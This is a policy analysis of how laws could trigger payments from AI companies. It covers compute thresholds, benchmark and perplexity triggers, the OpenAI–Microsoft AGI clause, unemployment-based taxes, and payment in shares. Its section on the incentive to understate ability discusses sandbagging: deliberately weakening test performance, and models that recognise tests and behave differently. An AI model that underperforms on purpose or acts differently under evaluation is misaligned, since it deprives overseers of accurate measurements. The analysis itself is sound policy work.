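A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 800 years to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations, while 10,000 such chips would take 29 days.

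The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and gives its developer extra duties. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither rule counts computing power used after training, when a model can attempt a problem many times or reason at length before it answers. According to Ansari, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that does more work on each question.

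The Sanders bill uses a threshold of 10^25 operations in its definition of AI services. The threshold matters mainly for companies that rent their computing power or sell other companies' models, because a developer that runs models at scale in its own data center counts as an AI business anyway. Companies that rent or resell would owe nothing unless they also passed the $200 million receipts test.

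### How the Sanders line would move

The Treasury would have to adjust the threshold every year, in coordination with the Commerce Department, to keep it equivalent to 10^25 operations as training becomes more efficient. The threshold would fall if developers needed fewer operations to reach the same ability.

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly this happens. They described a model's ability with a simple equation:

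*ability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

Here *k* measures how much a model improves when its developer uses more computing power with the same methods, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in each family shared methods and data. The average *k* was 0.168. They then calculated that *b* had risen by 0.297 a year among the best models. The computing power needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

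At that rate, the Sanders line would fall to about 1.7 × 10^24 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. The 10,000 chips would then reach it in 19 hours instead of 29 days.

But the rate depends heavily on which models the Treasury studies.

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Line after one year | Line after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | None | 10^25 | 10^25 |
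| LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Average of the three families | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times | 5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Top of the range | 50 times | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 |

After two years, the line based on LLaMA 2 would be 25 times as high as the one based on LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Other researchers also disagree. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain dangerous AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A company that stood to lose half its shares would have a strong reason to challenge the Treasury's choice in court.

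The adjustment could also catch companies that had done nothing new. Suppose a company rents its computing power and earns $300 million a year from a model it trained in 2025 with 5 × 10^24 operations. When the bill becomes law, the model is below the line. A year later the line has fallen to 1.7 × 10^24, and the company owes half its shares for the same model. The lower line makes little sense for this model, because the company trained it with the less efficient methods of 2025. The Treasury could avoid the problem by comparing each model with the line for the year its developer trained it.

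Even with that correction, the line would stay at a level of ability that was impressive when the bill became law, and as AI improved, ordinary customer service software might reach it. A legislator who wanted to cover only the frontier could move the line with the best models, for instance by covering any model less than a year behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside safety audits, uses a 12-month threshold but acknowledges problems with time-based thresholds. One is that a company could fall out of coverage just because a rival had improved. That would be acceptable for a yearly charge but odd for a permanent transfer of shares.

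### California's fixed line

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations stays fixed until the legislature changes it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer in 2026 can match the ability of a 10^26 model from 2025 with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and the new model would not qualify as a frontier model under the law.

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which summarizes a December post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

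SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic. As a reply to backslashN points out, "most" means that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above the 10^26 threshold, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. A tax on revenue from models above 10^26 would have a more serious problem, since much of Anthropic's revenue might be exempt, and a company that trained only models efficient enough to stay below the threshold would owe nothing.

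*The Closing Window* describes another problem for safety rules. As efficiency improves, people could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that no government monitors. This would matter less for a tax, because a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in sales is hard to hide, whatever hardware it uses to train its models.

### Test scores

Instead of using computing power as a proxy for ability, a law could set a threshold score on a test of ability. It is hard to choose a score that will still be meaningful when a model reaches it. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. If Congress had set a threshold of 20% in November, it would have looked distant but could have taken effect within weeks. Reaching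 it would also have been weak evidence that AI could do the work of an accountant or a nurse.

Some thresholds would never take effect because no model could reach the required score. MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting their MMLU scores. A law that required companies to pay once a model scored 95% would have collected nothing.

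A combined index avoids some of these problems because officials can add harder tests when the old ones become too easy. The research group Epoch AI publishes one based on the method of Ho and colleagues, and its top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o3 model scores 147.1, with a 90% confidence interval from 145.3 to 148.5, a range equal to almost three months of progress. With a threshold of 147, it would be unclear whether o3 had passed. A law could require the whole interval to be above the threshold, which would delay payment slightly but avoid charging a company because of a measurement error.

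The choice of tests would still affect who paid first. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding test than their overall ability predicted, and lower on a test that involved images, so an index with more coding tests would put Anthropic over the threshold sooner. Splitting one test into two similar halves would nearly double its weight. These technical choices are harmless in a research paper, but companies would lobby over them if billions of dollars depended on the result.

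### How well a model predicts text

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain they are about that token. If a model gives each correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probability is one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers often use its logarithm, called loss.

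Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI. A legislator could use perplexity as a threshold for requiring payment, though Pachocki did not propose this. Perplexity has the advantage of measuring general ability without relying on test questions that soon become too easy.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

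| OpenAI model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A trigger set at a loss of 0.88 would have required OpenAI to pay for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, which was considerably more capable. It would also have encouraged the company to put more effort into reinforcement learning, because improvements made that way would not have required payment. Kaplan considers that shift a safety risk.

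The measure can also mislead in the other direction. According to Radar Digital, an outside assessment found that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025, without a matching increase in ability. Researchers do not agree on why.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, as the LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a passage. A company that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that divides it into 1,250 reports 0.8. The second company would reach a threshold first without having a better model. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this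 was not hard. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix it, although the government would have to keep those texts secret so that developers could not train on them.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

The best-known capability trigger was in a private contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer. From 2019, the contract provided that Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from the first announcement to its end.

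| Date | What counted as AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's charter had a general definition | Microsoft's license covered technology from before AGI |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits for early investors | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and the sharing of revenue |
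| February 2026 | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Nothing, since fixed dates and a cap on payments replaced the clause |

The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This was a reasonable statement of a company's goal but a poor contract term. It listed no jobs and left open whether "most" meant most tasks, most occupations or most of the wages people earn. It was therefore unclear whether a system that could do 60% of office tasks but no plumbing would qualify.

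The 2023 definition replaced that question with a sum of money, the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled. The test was whether OpenAI's systems had "the ability" to generate those profits, which requires a forecast rather than a count of profits already earned. The definition also gave up the main advantage of a capability trigger. If a company has to show that it can earn $100 billion before the trigger takes effect, a legislator could more easily tax the profits when they arrive.

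In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have a panel of experts verify AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that revenue sharing would continue until the panel did so. Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or after 2030, whichever came first. The deal also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power.

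The panel never had to decide, because on 27 April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. It kept its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license became non-exclusive. The Decoder reports that OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, and that both companies said the new terms were clearer and more predictable.

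OpenAI and Microsoft gave up on defining AGI even though they had good lawyers, detailed knowledge of the technology and a great deal of money at stake. This should make legislators cautious, but it does not prove that a milestone cannot work. The companies were renegotiating much else at the same time, and AGI is an especially vague milestone. They would have argued less about the meaning of a score on a named index.

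The contract also differed from a tax in who gained from the milestone. OpenAI would have benefited from declaring AGI early, because its payments to Microsoft would have stopped. Microsoft had a strong incentive to dispute the declaration, so each company could check the other. Under a compensation trigger, the developer would lose by reaching the milestone, and the government would know far less than Microsoft did.

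### Who would certify a milestone

A government could appoint its own panel or hire an outside evaluator, but either would depend on the company for evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, the AI testing organization METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

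A law could give certifiers a right of access and let them keep what they see confidential, as tax officials already do with tax returns. The remaining problem is that honest experts may disagree. A safety assessor can report that the evidence is unclear and recommend caution, but a panel deciding whether a company owes $50 billion has to answer yes or no. The company will want to see and contest the evidence, while rivals and the public would have to accept the ruling without seeing that evidence, because it would be confidential.

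### The incentive to understate ability

If a developer must pay when its AI reaches a milestone, it has a reason to make the AI appear less capable than it is. It could give a model too little computing time during the official test, or train it to do badly on the kind of question the test contains. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most measures, but agreed that a developer could easily sabotage a model's performance on a known set of texts.

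Scores could be too low even if the company were honest. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognizing tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently.

Competition discourages developers from understating what their models can do, because they need high scores to attract customers and investors. Customers can also run many of the tests themselves. A company would struggle to advertise its model as the world's best while telling the Treasury that it was mediocre. Understating is more plausible for a model that the company uses only internally, or for an ability that the test measures but buyers don't value.

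A simpler way for a company to stay under a compute threshold is to train a slightly smaller model. The equation from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much ability the model would lose, which can be compared with the 0.55 points that the best models gained each year.

| Reduction in training compute | Ability lost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 points | 1 day |
| Half | 0.12 points | 2.5 months |
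| Nine-tenths | 0.39 points | 8 months |

Under the Sanders bill, a developer worth $40 billion that was about to slightly exceed the threshold would save $20 billion by accepting a one-day delay, provided nothing else made it an AI business. A developer that needed ten times the threshold to compete would lose much more by staying below it. The yearly adjustment makes avoidance harder because the threshold falls as methods improve. To stay below it, a company would have to hold its models at the same ability year after year while its rivals moved ahead.

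Smaller steps would further weaken the incentive to hide capabilities. If each additional five points on an index gave the public warrants for another 1% of the company, hiding a few points would save the company little. A law could also treat a company's statements to investors and customers as evidence against it, or presume that any large developer had reached the milestone unless it let examiners test its best internal model.

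### Whether safety rules should use the same line

With a shared threshold, companies would count their training compute once, and courts would interpret one definition instead of two. Several governments have already adopted California's definition of a frontier model, so Congress could attach a payment to it with little new drafting.

A safety threshold should be low and sensitive, because a missed danger could kill people, while an unnecessary safety report takes some staff time. But transferring half a company's shares unnecessarily would be a very serious error, so a payment threshold has to be reliable.

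Companies' own thresholds are clearly of the sensitive kind. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares how much AI must speed up AI research before leading developers' promised precautions apply. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, better methods and more computing power normally produce the equivalent of a ninefold increase in compute each year, so doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold increase.

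Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could detect a doubling in the rate of progress. With simulated data and a moderate amount of noise, it did so within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In the real data, the index showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of a doubling. A safety team would investigate that result much as it would a full doubling. But if a doubling meant that companies owed the public part of their shares, the missing 0.05 would determine whether they owed anything.

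Tying payments to the same threshold as safety rules could also make safety information less reliable. Developers choose many of their own safety thresholds and tests, and they would have reason to choose less demanding tests if a worrying result led to a tax bill. Congress could let the tax and the safety rules use the same compute records, which officials can check independently, while barring the Treasury from using safety test results. The tax would then miss some capable models, but companies could look for dangers without increasing their tax bills.

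## Triggers set by unemployment

A trigger based on the national unemployment rate would be out of AI developers' control, whereas they could avoid one based on capability by making their models look weaker than they are. It would also need no new inspectors or expert panels, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics already estimates the rate every month from a survey of about 60,000 households. The rate comes close to measuring job loss, the harm that many people fear most from AI. Its main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish jobs lost to AI from those lost to other causes, such as a banking crisis or a pandemic.

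### How the Casar bill works

The Casar bill, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, would place a yearly excise tax on companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It excludes some research and nonprofit uses. A covered company would calculate two amounts and owe the larger:

- a token-based charge, which is a percentage of the market value of the tokens its models process
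- a transaction-based charge, which is a percentage of what customers pay for its AI services, plus the value of certain dealings with related companies

Both percentages depend on U-4, a measure of unemployment slightly broader than the official rate. While U-4 is 5% or less, the calculation is:

*tax = the larger of (2% × value of tokens) and (3% × AI transactions)*

Above 5%, formulas in the bill raise both percentages as unemployment rises.

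The token-based charge is larger only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI transactions. Suppose a developer processes tokens worth $100 million at market prices, but gives half of them to free users and collects $50 million for the rest. The developer owes the token-based charge of $2 million, because the transaction-based charge is only $1.5 million. If it had collected $80 million, it would owe $2.4 million on its transactions.

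In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar gave a different reason for having two measures, saying that taxing the higher one would stop companies from gaming the system by redefining the token. But taxing a percentage of the tokens' value already prevents most of that, because a company that splits each token in two processes twice as many tokens, each worth half as much. The token measure is more useful for taxing AI that companies give away, although the Treasury would have to decide what a free user's tokens are worth. It could start with the prices business customers pay, but few free users would pay that much.

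Open-weight models need a separate rule, because anyone can download one and run it without paying the developer. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar explains that the company running the model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A bank that processed $10 million worth of tokens on a downloaded model would owe $200,000 if it had used the model to replace clerks, and nothing if it had used the model only to answer customers faster. Many projects do both, and a bank that let 50 clerks retire without hiring successors could argue that the model had only helped the remaining staff. If the bank bought the same tokens from OpenAI, OpenAI would owe the tax whatever the bank's reasons for using them.

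### Who counts as unemployed

The official rate, which BLS calls U-3, counts people who have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. U-4 adds discouraged workers, who want a job and have looked within the past year but have stopped because they believe there is no work for them:

*U-4 = (unemployed + discouraged workers) ÷ (labor force + discouraged workers)*

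The labor force is everyone who has a job or counts as unemployed. A country with a labor force of 170 million, 6.8 million unemployed people and 400,000 discouraged workers, which are round numbers close to the American ones, has an official unemployment rate of 4.0%. Its U-4 rate, which also counts the discouraged workers, is 4.2%. U-4 is usually only a few tenths of a point above the official rate. A Tax Foundation analysis of AI taxes gives an official rate of 4.4%. At that rate, U-4 would probably be below 5% and the bill's starting rates would apply.

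Casar's choice of U-4 makes sense, since people whose occupation has disappeared may give up looking for work. But U-4 leaves out most people who stop working. Suppose AI eliminates two million jobs in the economy just described. If everyone who lost a job kept looking for another, U-4 would rise to 5.4% and the tax rates would go up. If half retired early or went back to college, U-4 would reach only 4.8% and the tax rates would not change. Neither U-3 nor U-4 would register a programmer who found new work at half the pay.

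### What the tax would pay for

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, modeled on the New Deal agency that employed millions in the 1930s. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits in 17 areas, including child care, housing and local news. Grant recipients would have to hire adults for at least 30 hours a week, with health insurance comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A human would have to perform the main duties of each job. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could go to existing training programs.

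OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year in late 2026. At the starting rate of 3%, it would owe $1.5 billion a year if all of that revenue counted, and more if its tokens, including free ones, were worth over $75 billion. If each job cost $60,000 a year in pay, insurance and overhead, $1.5 billion would pay for 25,000 jobs. One percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and employing them all would cost $102 billion a year. Raising that much at a 3% rate would require AI sales of $3.4 trillion a year.

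Casar's answer is that the money would grow with the problem, because companies that replace workers buy more AI. The growth would help less than it seems. Suppose an employer replaces a worker who cost $60,000 a year with AI services costing $12,000. The AI company's tax rises by 3% of $12,000, or $360, which is 0.6% of what a replacement job would cost. The general rule is:

*jobs funded per job lost = tax rate × AI's price as a share of the old job's cost*

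Even at a tax rate of 20%, the revenue from replacing 1,000 workers would fund only 40 jobs. Most of the money for a large jobs program would therefore have to come from AI that replaces nobody, such as AI that helps doctors or entertains teenagers.

Rep. Greg Casar also wants the tax to slow job losses. The same example suggests that it would do little, since switching to AI saves the employer $48,000 and the AI company could pass on at most $360 in tax. Casar's office says the tax would help cancel out the tax advantage of automating a job. Employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, or $4,590 on a $60,000 salary, so $360 would offset less than a tenth of that advantage. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes how the two aims conflict: a tax high enough to sharply reduce AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial money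 probably does little to slow AI. At its starting rates, Casar's tax is clearly the second kind.

The jobs program also has a timing problem, because the bill gives priority to permanent jobs but the tax rate falls when unemployment falls. A hospital that hired 100 permanent aides during a slump might lose its grant during the recovery, unless AI sales had grown enough to make up for the lower rate or the fund had saved money in advance.

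### The Schatz plan and the Bores conditions

Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported in February that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned two bills, one of which would set off "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) described the quarters as consecutive. Schatz is not known to have introduced either bill.

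The automatic response under Schatz's rule would require regulators and federal grant and loan programs to give priority to employment, but it would not charge AI companies anything. The other bill would impose an excise tax on AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, living stipends and public jobs, apparently regardless of the unemployment rate. Schatz's rule would become a compensation trigger only if Congress linked it to the tax, for example by starting the tax when unemployment passed 5.5%.

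Alex Bores's plan, which would also give the government warrants in AI companies, would base payments on signs other than unemployment. Blockchain.News' *NY Lawmaker Proposes AI Dividend Tax to Fund Direct Payments to Americans* says payments would begin when AI "meaningfully displaces human labor." The signs would be a lasting fall in labor force participation, wage compression, and productivity growth without new jobs. They could reveal damage that an unemployment rate misses, including the early retirements and pay cuts described above.

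Each sign would need a precise definition before a court or tax office could use it. Participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, has fallen since 2000 largely because the population has aged. A rule could avoid that problem by counting only people aged 25 to 54. The Tax Foundation put their participation rate at 83.7% and judged the labor market stronger than in most of the 2010s. "Wage compression" is more troublesome because economists usually use it to mean a narrowing gap between high and low pay. The gap narrowed after the pandemic, when the lowest-paid workers got the largest raises, which few people would consider a reason to compensate the public.

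Productivity has also grown without job growth before. In 2002 and 2003, output per hour grew by more than 3% a year, while the total number of jobs kept falling until the summer of 2003. Labor force participation among people aged 25 to 54 fell too. Two of Bores's three signs were therefore present about 20 years before ChatGPT. Requiring all three would prevent some false alarms, but it would also delay help if AI destroyed jobs without reducing the pay of remaining workers.

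### How often the Schatz rule would have fired without AI

The table applies Schatz's rule to official unemployment figures since 2001. In the table, the trigger is met when the quarterly average, rounded to one decimal place, is above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters.

| Quarters that would have set off the rule | Unemployment | Main cause | First quarter back at 5.5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|
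| January–June 2002 | 5.7%, then 5.8% | The end of the dot-com boom and the 2001 recession | July–September 2004 |
| July–December 2008 | 6.0%, then 6.9% | The housing and financial crisis | January–March 2015 |
| April–September 2020 | 13.0%, then 8.8% | The COVID-19 pandemic | July–September 2021 |

The rule would have been triggered three times, each time for a reason unrelated to modern AI, and would have stayed in force for nearly nine years in total. It would not have been triggered since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released and AI became a plausible cause of widespread job losses. The Casar bill's higher rates would have applied more often, because U-4 was above 5% for about half of the period.

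The rule would also have triggered late. The 2001 recession ended in November, seven months before the end of the second qualifying quarter. In 2020, unemployment peaked at 14.8% in April, but the rule would not have triggered until BLS published the September figure in October.

The case for an automatic rule, according to Axios, is that AI could change the job market faster than Congress can agree on a response. In all three recessions, however, Congress passed extra unemployment benefits before Schatz's rule would have been triggered, in March 2002, June 2008 and March 2020. An automatic rule could still be useful if Congress becomes more divided, but this one would have to trigger sooner to serve its purpose.

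A shorter waiting period would help in a sudden crisis, as would a rule based on how fast unemployment is rising. The economist Claudia Sahm devised one that fires when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. It identifies all three recessions within a few months of their start, but it also fired in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed.

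Job losses from AI might be too gradual for Sahm's rule. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points every year, it would go from 4% to 8% in ten years without ever triggering the rule. Schatz's threshold would be met in the fourth year. A law could use both tests and respond when either is met, but this would produce more false alarms.

### What is known about AI and job losses

Widespread AI-driven unemployment had yet to appear by October 2026, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The Tax Foundation says there is a "weak" case that AI is the main cause of slow hiring in entry-level office jobs. It cites Yale Budget Lab research that found workforce changes similar to those that accompanied earlier technologies such as personal computers. Sen. Banks (2026) describes a July Senate hearing at which experts largely played down the danger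 of mass unemployment.

Casar's office points to layoffs that AI has already caused at technology companies, law firms and banks. The unemployment rate can stay low despite such layoffs. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, and most find other work. Another 50,000 layoffs a month due to AI would increase that total by only 3%, which would be hard to detect in the national figures but serious for the people affected.

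Forecasts of unemployment from AI are much more alarming than the evidence so far. Senator Josh Hawley said in November 2025 that experts thought AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years (Warner, 2025). He and Senator Mark Warner proposed that large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department.

Such reports would improve public knowledge, but they would be a poor basis for a tax. An executive may exaggerate AI's role in a layoff, since investors would rather hear about efficiency than falling sales. If the report led to a tax bill for the industry, AI companies that were also large employers would have reason to attribute their layoffs to something else. Reports would also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. A law firm might stop hiring junior staff, or a travel agency might close because its customers plan their trips with a chatbot.

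Statistical comparisons are more promising. Liya Palagashvili of George Mason University's Mercatus Center told the July hearing that employers should add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file, so that officials could see which jobs were shrinking. She also suggested linking surveys of businesses' AI use to data on their hiring and pay. Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) has a bill with Casar to study AI's effects on work, and the Casar tax bill would authorize $20 million a year for BLS to collect data on those effects, including pay cuts and reduced hours.

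With better data, a trigger could compare unemployment in occupations heavily exposed to AI with unemployment in the rest of the workforce. It might apply only if the rate among exposed workers had risen at least one percentage point more than the rate among everyone else. The pandemic would probably not have met this test, because it hit restaurants and hotels much harder than offices. The dot-com crash might have, since many programmers lost their jobs. Officials would also have to decide which occupations were exposed, and the comparison would become less informative if displaced office workers took jobs that other people would have had.

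### What happened with unemployment benefits

Since 1970, a federal-state program in the United States has automatically extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is both high and rising. Under the standard test, the share of insured workers receiving regular benefits must be at least 5%, and at least 20% higher than its average in the same weeks of the previous two years.

The program has often started too late or not at all. People who use up their regular benefits drop out of the measured share, so that share can fall even if none of them has found a job. Only a few states met the test after the 2001 recession, which is one reason Congress passed temporary programs.

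Extended benefits have also stopped too early. States can choose an alternative test based on the total unemployment rate, but that rate must also be higher than in earlier years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer exceeded the rate of earlier years. Congress let states look back three years instead of two, but by 2012 states were failing even that test. Extended benefits ended in state after state while national unemployment was still about 8%.

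If AI permanently eliminated millions of jobs, unemployment would eventually level off. A compensation trigger that required rising unemployment would then let AI companies stop paying, even though the jobs had not come back. The Casar bill avoids this problem by using only the level of unemployment.

Senator Ron Wyden's proposed reform of unemployment benefits also uses a level of unemployment as its trigger. According to Blake, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the standard maximum of 26 weeks. If the test used the monthly national rate, it would have been met from March 2009 to the end of 2011, and again from April to July 2020. It would not be met if AI raised unemployment from 4% to 8%, even though almost seven million more people would be unemployed.

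### Insurance without proof of cause

Supporters can reply that a rule meant as insurance does not need to establish why people lost their jobs. Some farmers already buy insurance of this kind, which pays every policyholder in a district when rainfall drops below a set level, without inspecting any fields. Payment is fast and cheap to administer, but a farmer whose crops survived the drought gets money, while one who lost everything to insects gets none.

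There is a strong argument for helping people out of work without first proving that AI caused their job losses. A laid-off accountant needs income or a new job just as much if the cause was a recession. Proof could also take years, since economists still argue about the effects of earlier technologies. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting to fears of job losses could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without support. It recommends policies that the government can scale up as AI's effects become clearer.

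But the argument shows only that the government should help the unemployed whatever the cause, not that AI companies should pay. A drought insurer agrees to cover the loss and collects premiums beforehand, whereas AI companies would receive no premium for covering a recession. Casar justifies charging them by arguing that the tax falls on something that grows as unemployment grows. That is true only if AI is replacing workers. In an ordinary recession, customers may cut their spending on AI along with everything else.

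Suppose a developer has AI revenue of $10 billion and owes $300 million at the 3% rate. A banking crisis then reduces its revenue to $9 billion and raises unemployment enough to increase the rate to, say, 5%. The developer now owes $450 million, although its revenue has fallen and it had nothing to do with the crisis.

The harm to the wider economy would probably be small. If the covered companies had $200 billion in combined AI revenue, two extra percentage points would cost them $4 billion, in an economy that produces more than $30 trillion a year. The government would also spend the money on jobs, which would help offset the tax's effect. AI companies and their customers would therefore bear most of the cost of ignoring what caused the unemployment.

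As a partial safeguard, the Casar bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which would have been useful in 2020. But mass unemployment caused by AI could also qualify as such an emergency, so an administration friendly to the industry might suspend the tax when the jobs program needed the most money.

Under Wyden's October proposals, unemployment would determine how much the government spent on benefits, but not how much data center operators owed. *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) describes an excise tax on the operators to fund help for workers, alongside the draft bill that extends benefits in downturns. If Congress saved some of the revenue in good years, it could pay for more help in a recession without raising the tax. But the operators would pay from the start, even if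 AI never caused unusual job losses, and Congress would have to leave the savings alone until workers needed them.

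## Paying in cash or in shares, and who receives the money

Once a trigger is met, the company can pay in cash or in shares, and the law must specify who receives the payment. The Casar bill would collect cash every year and spend it on jobs, while the Sanders bill would collect shares and hold them.

Whether a company pays a modest charge in cash or in shares matters less than it seems. Suppose a company worth $100 billion owes the public $10 billion and has no spare cash. It could sell $10 billion of new shares to investors and give the government the money, or give the government the same shares directly. Either way, its existing owners would keep 90% of the company. If the government took the shares and sold them the next day, it would also have its $10 billion.

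The choice between cash and shares matters more if the government keeps the shares. A $10 billion stake in a $100 billion company would be worth $30 billion if the company tripled in value, $4 billion if its value fell to $40 billion, and nothing if it failed. A cash payment would give the public $10 billion in every case.

Paying in shares suits companies that lose money, and it makes very large charges possible. Investors could not supply in cash the $7 trillion that Sanders's office expects his fund to be worth. A company can also easily hand over half of its shares when nobody agrees on what it is worth, whereas a cash tax on its value would lead to a dispute.

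Shares usually carry votes. Sanders told reporters in June that control of voting shares would let the public prevent AI developments that harm people's lives, according to Roll Call. A cash tax would not give the public that power, although Congress could still regulate the companies directly.

### How a company would issue the shares

Under the Sanders bill, a company with 100 shares would give the fund 100 new ones. Issuing only 50 would leave the public with 50 out of 150, or a third. The general rule is:

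*new shares = existing shares × public's percentage ÷ (100% − public's percentage)*

The bill before the U.S. Congress applies this to each class of shares separately. If a founder held special shares with 60% of the votes, the fund would receive an equal number of special shares and the founder's votes would fall to 30%. The company's rules could not stop the transfer, even if they limited the number of shares or required a shareholder vote. A company that handed over too few shares would owe a penalty calculated with 60% instead of 50%.

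The company would also have to match every later share issue. If it sold 10 shares to investors, it would give the fund another 10. The same would apply to shares for staff, which would count on the day employees received them, even if the company had promised them years before the law existed.

Share buybacks could raise the public's stake above 50%, although American Action Forum describes it as permanently fixed at that level. Matching would only stop the stake from falling. If a company has 200 shares, half of them in the fund, and buys back 20 from private owners, the fund then holds 100 of the remaining 180, or 56%. If the company later gives 20 shares to staff, it still owes the fund 20 more, because the bill doesn't offset new shares against buybacks.

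### The cost of raising new money

Matching makes it expensive for a company to sell shares. Suppose a company with 2 billion shares outstanding is worth $500 billion after the transfer, or $250 a share. It then raises $10 billion from new investors, who will pay only if they get shares worth $10 billion. The company must give the fund the same number of shares for nothing, so the price would fall to $245.

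| Owner | Before | After, with matching | After, without matching |
|---|---|---|---|
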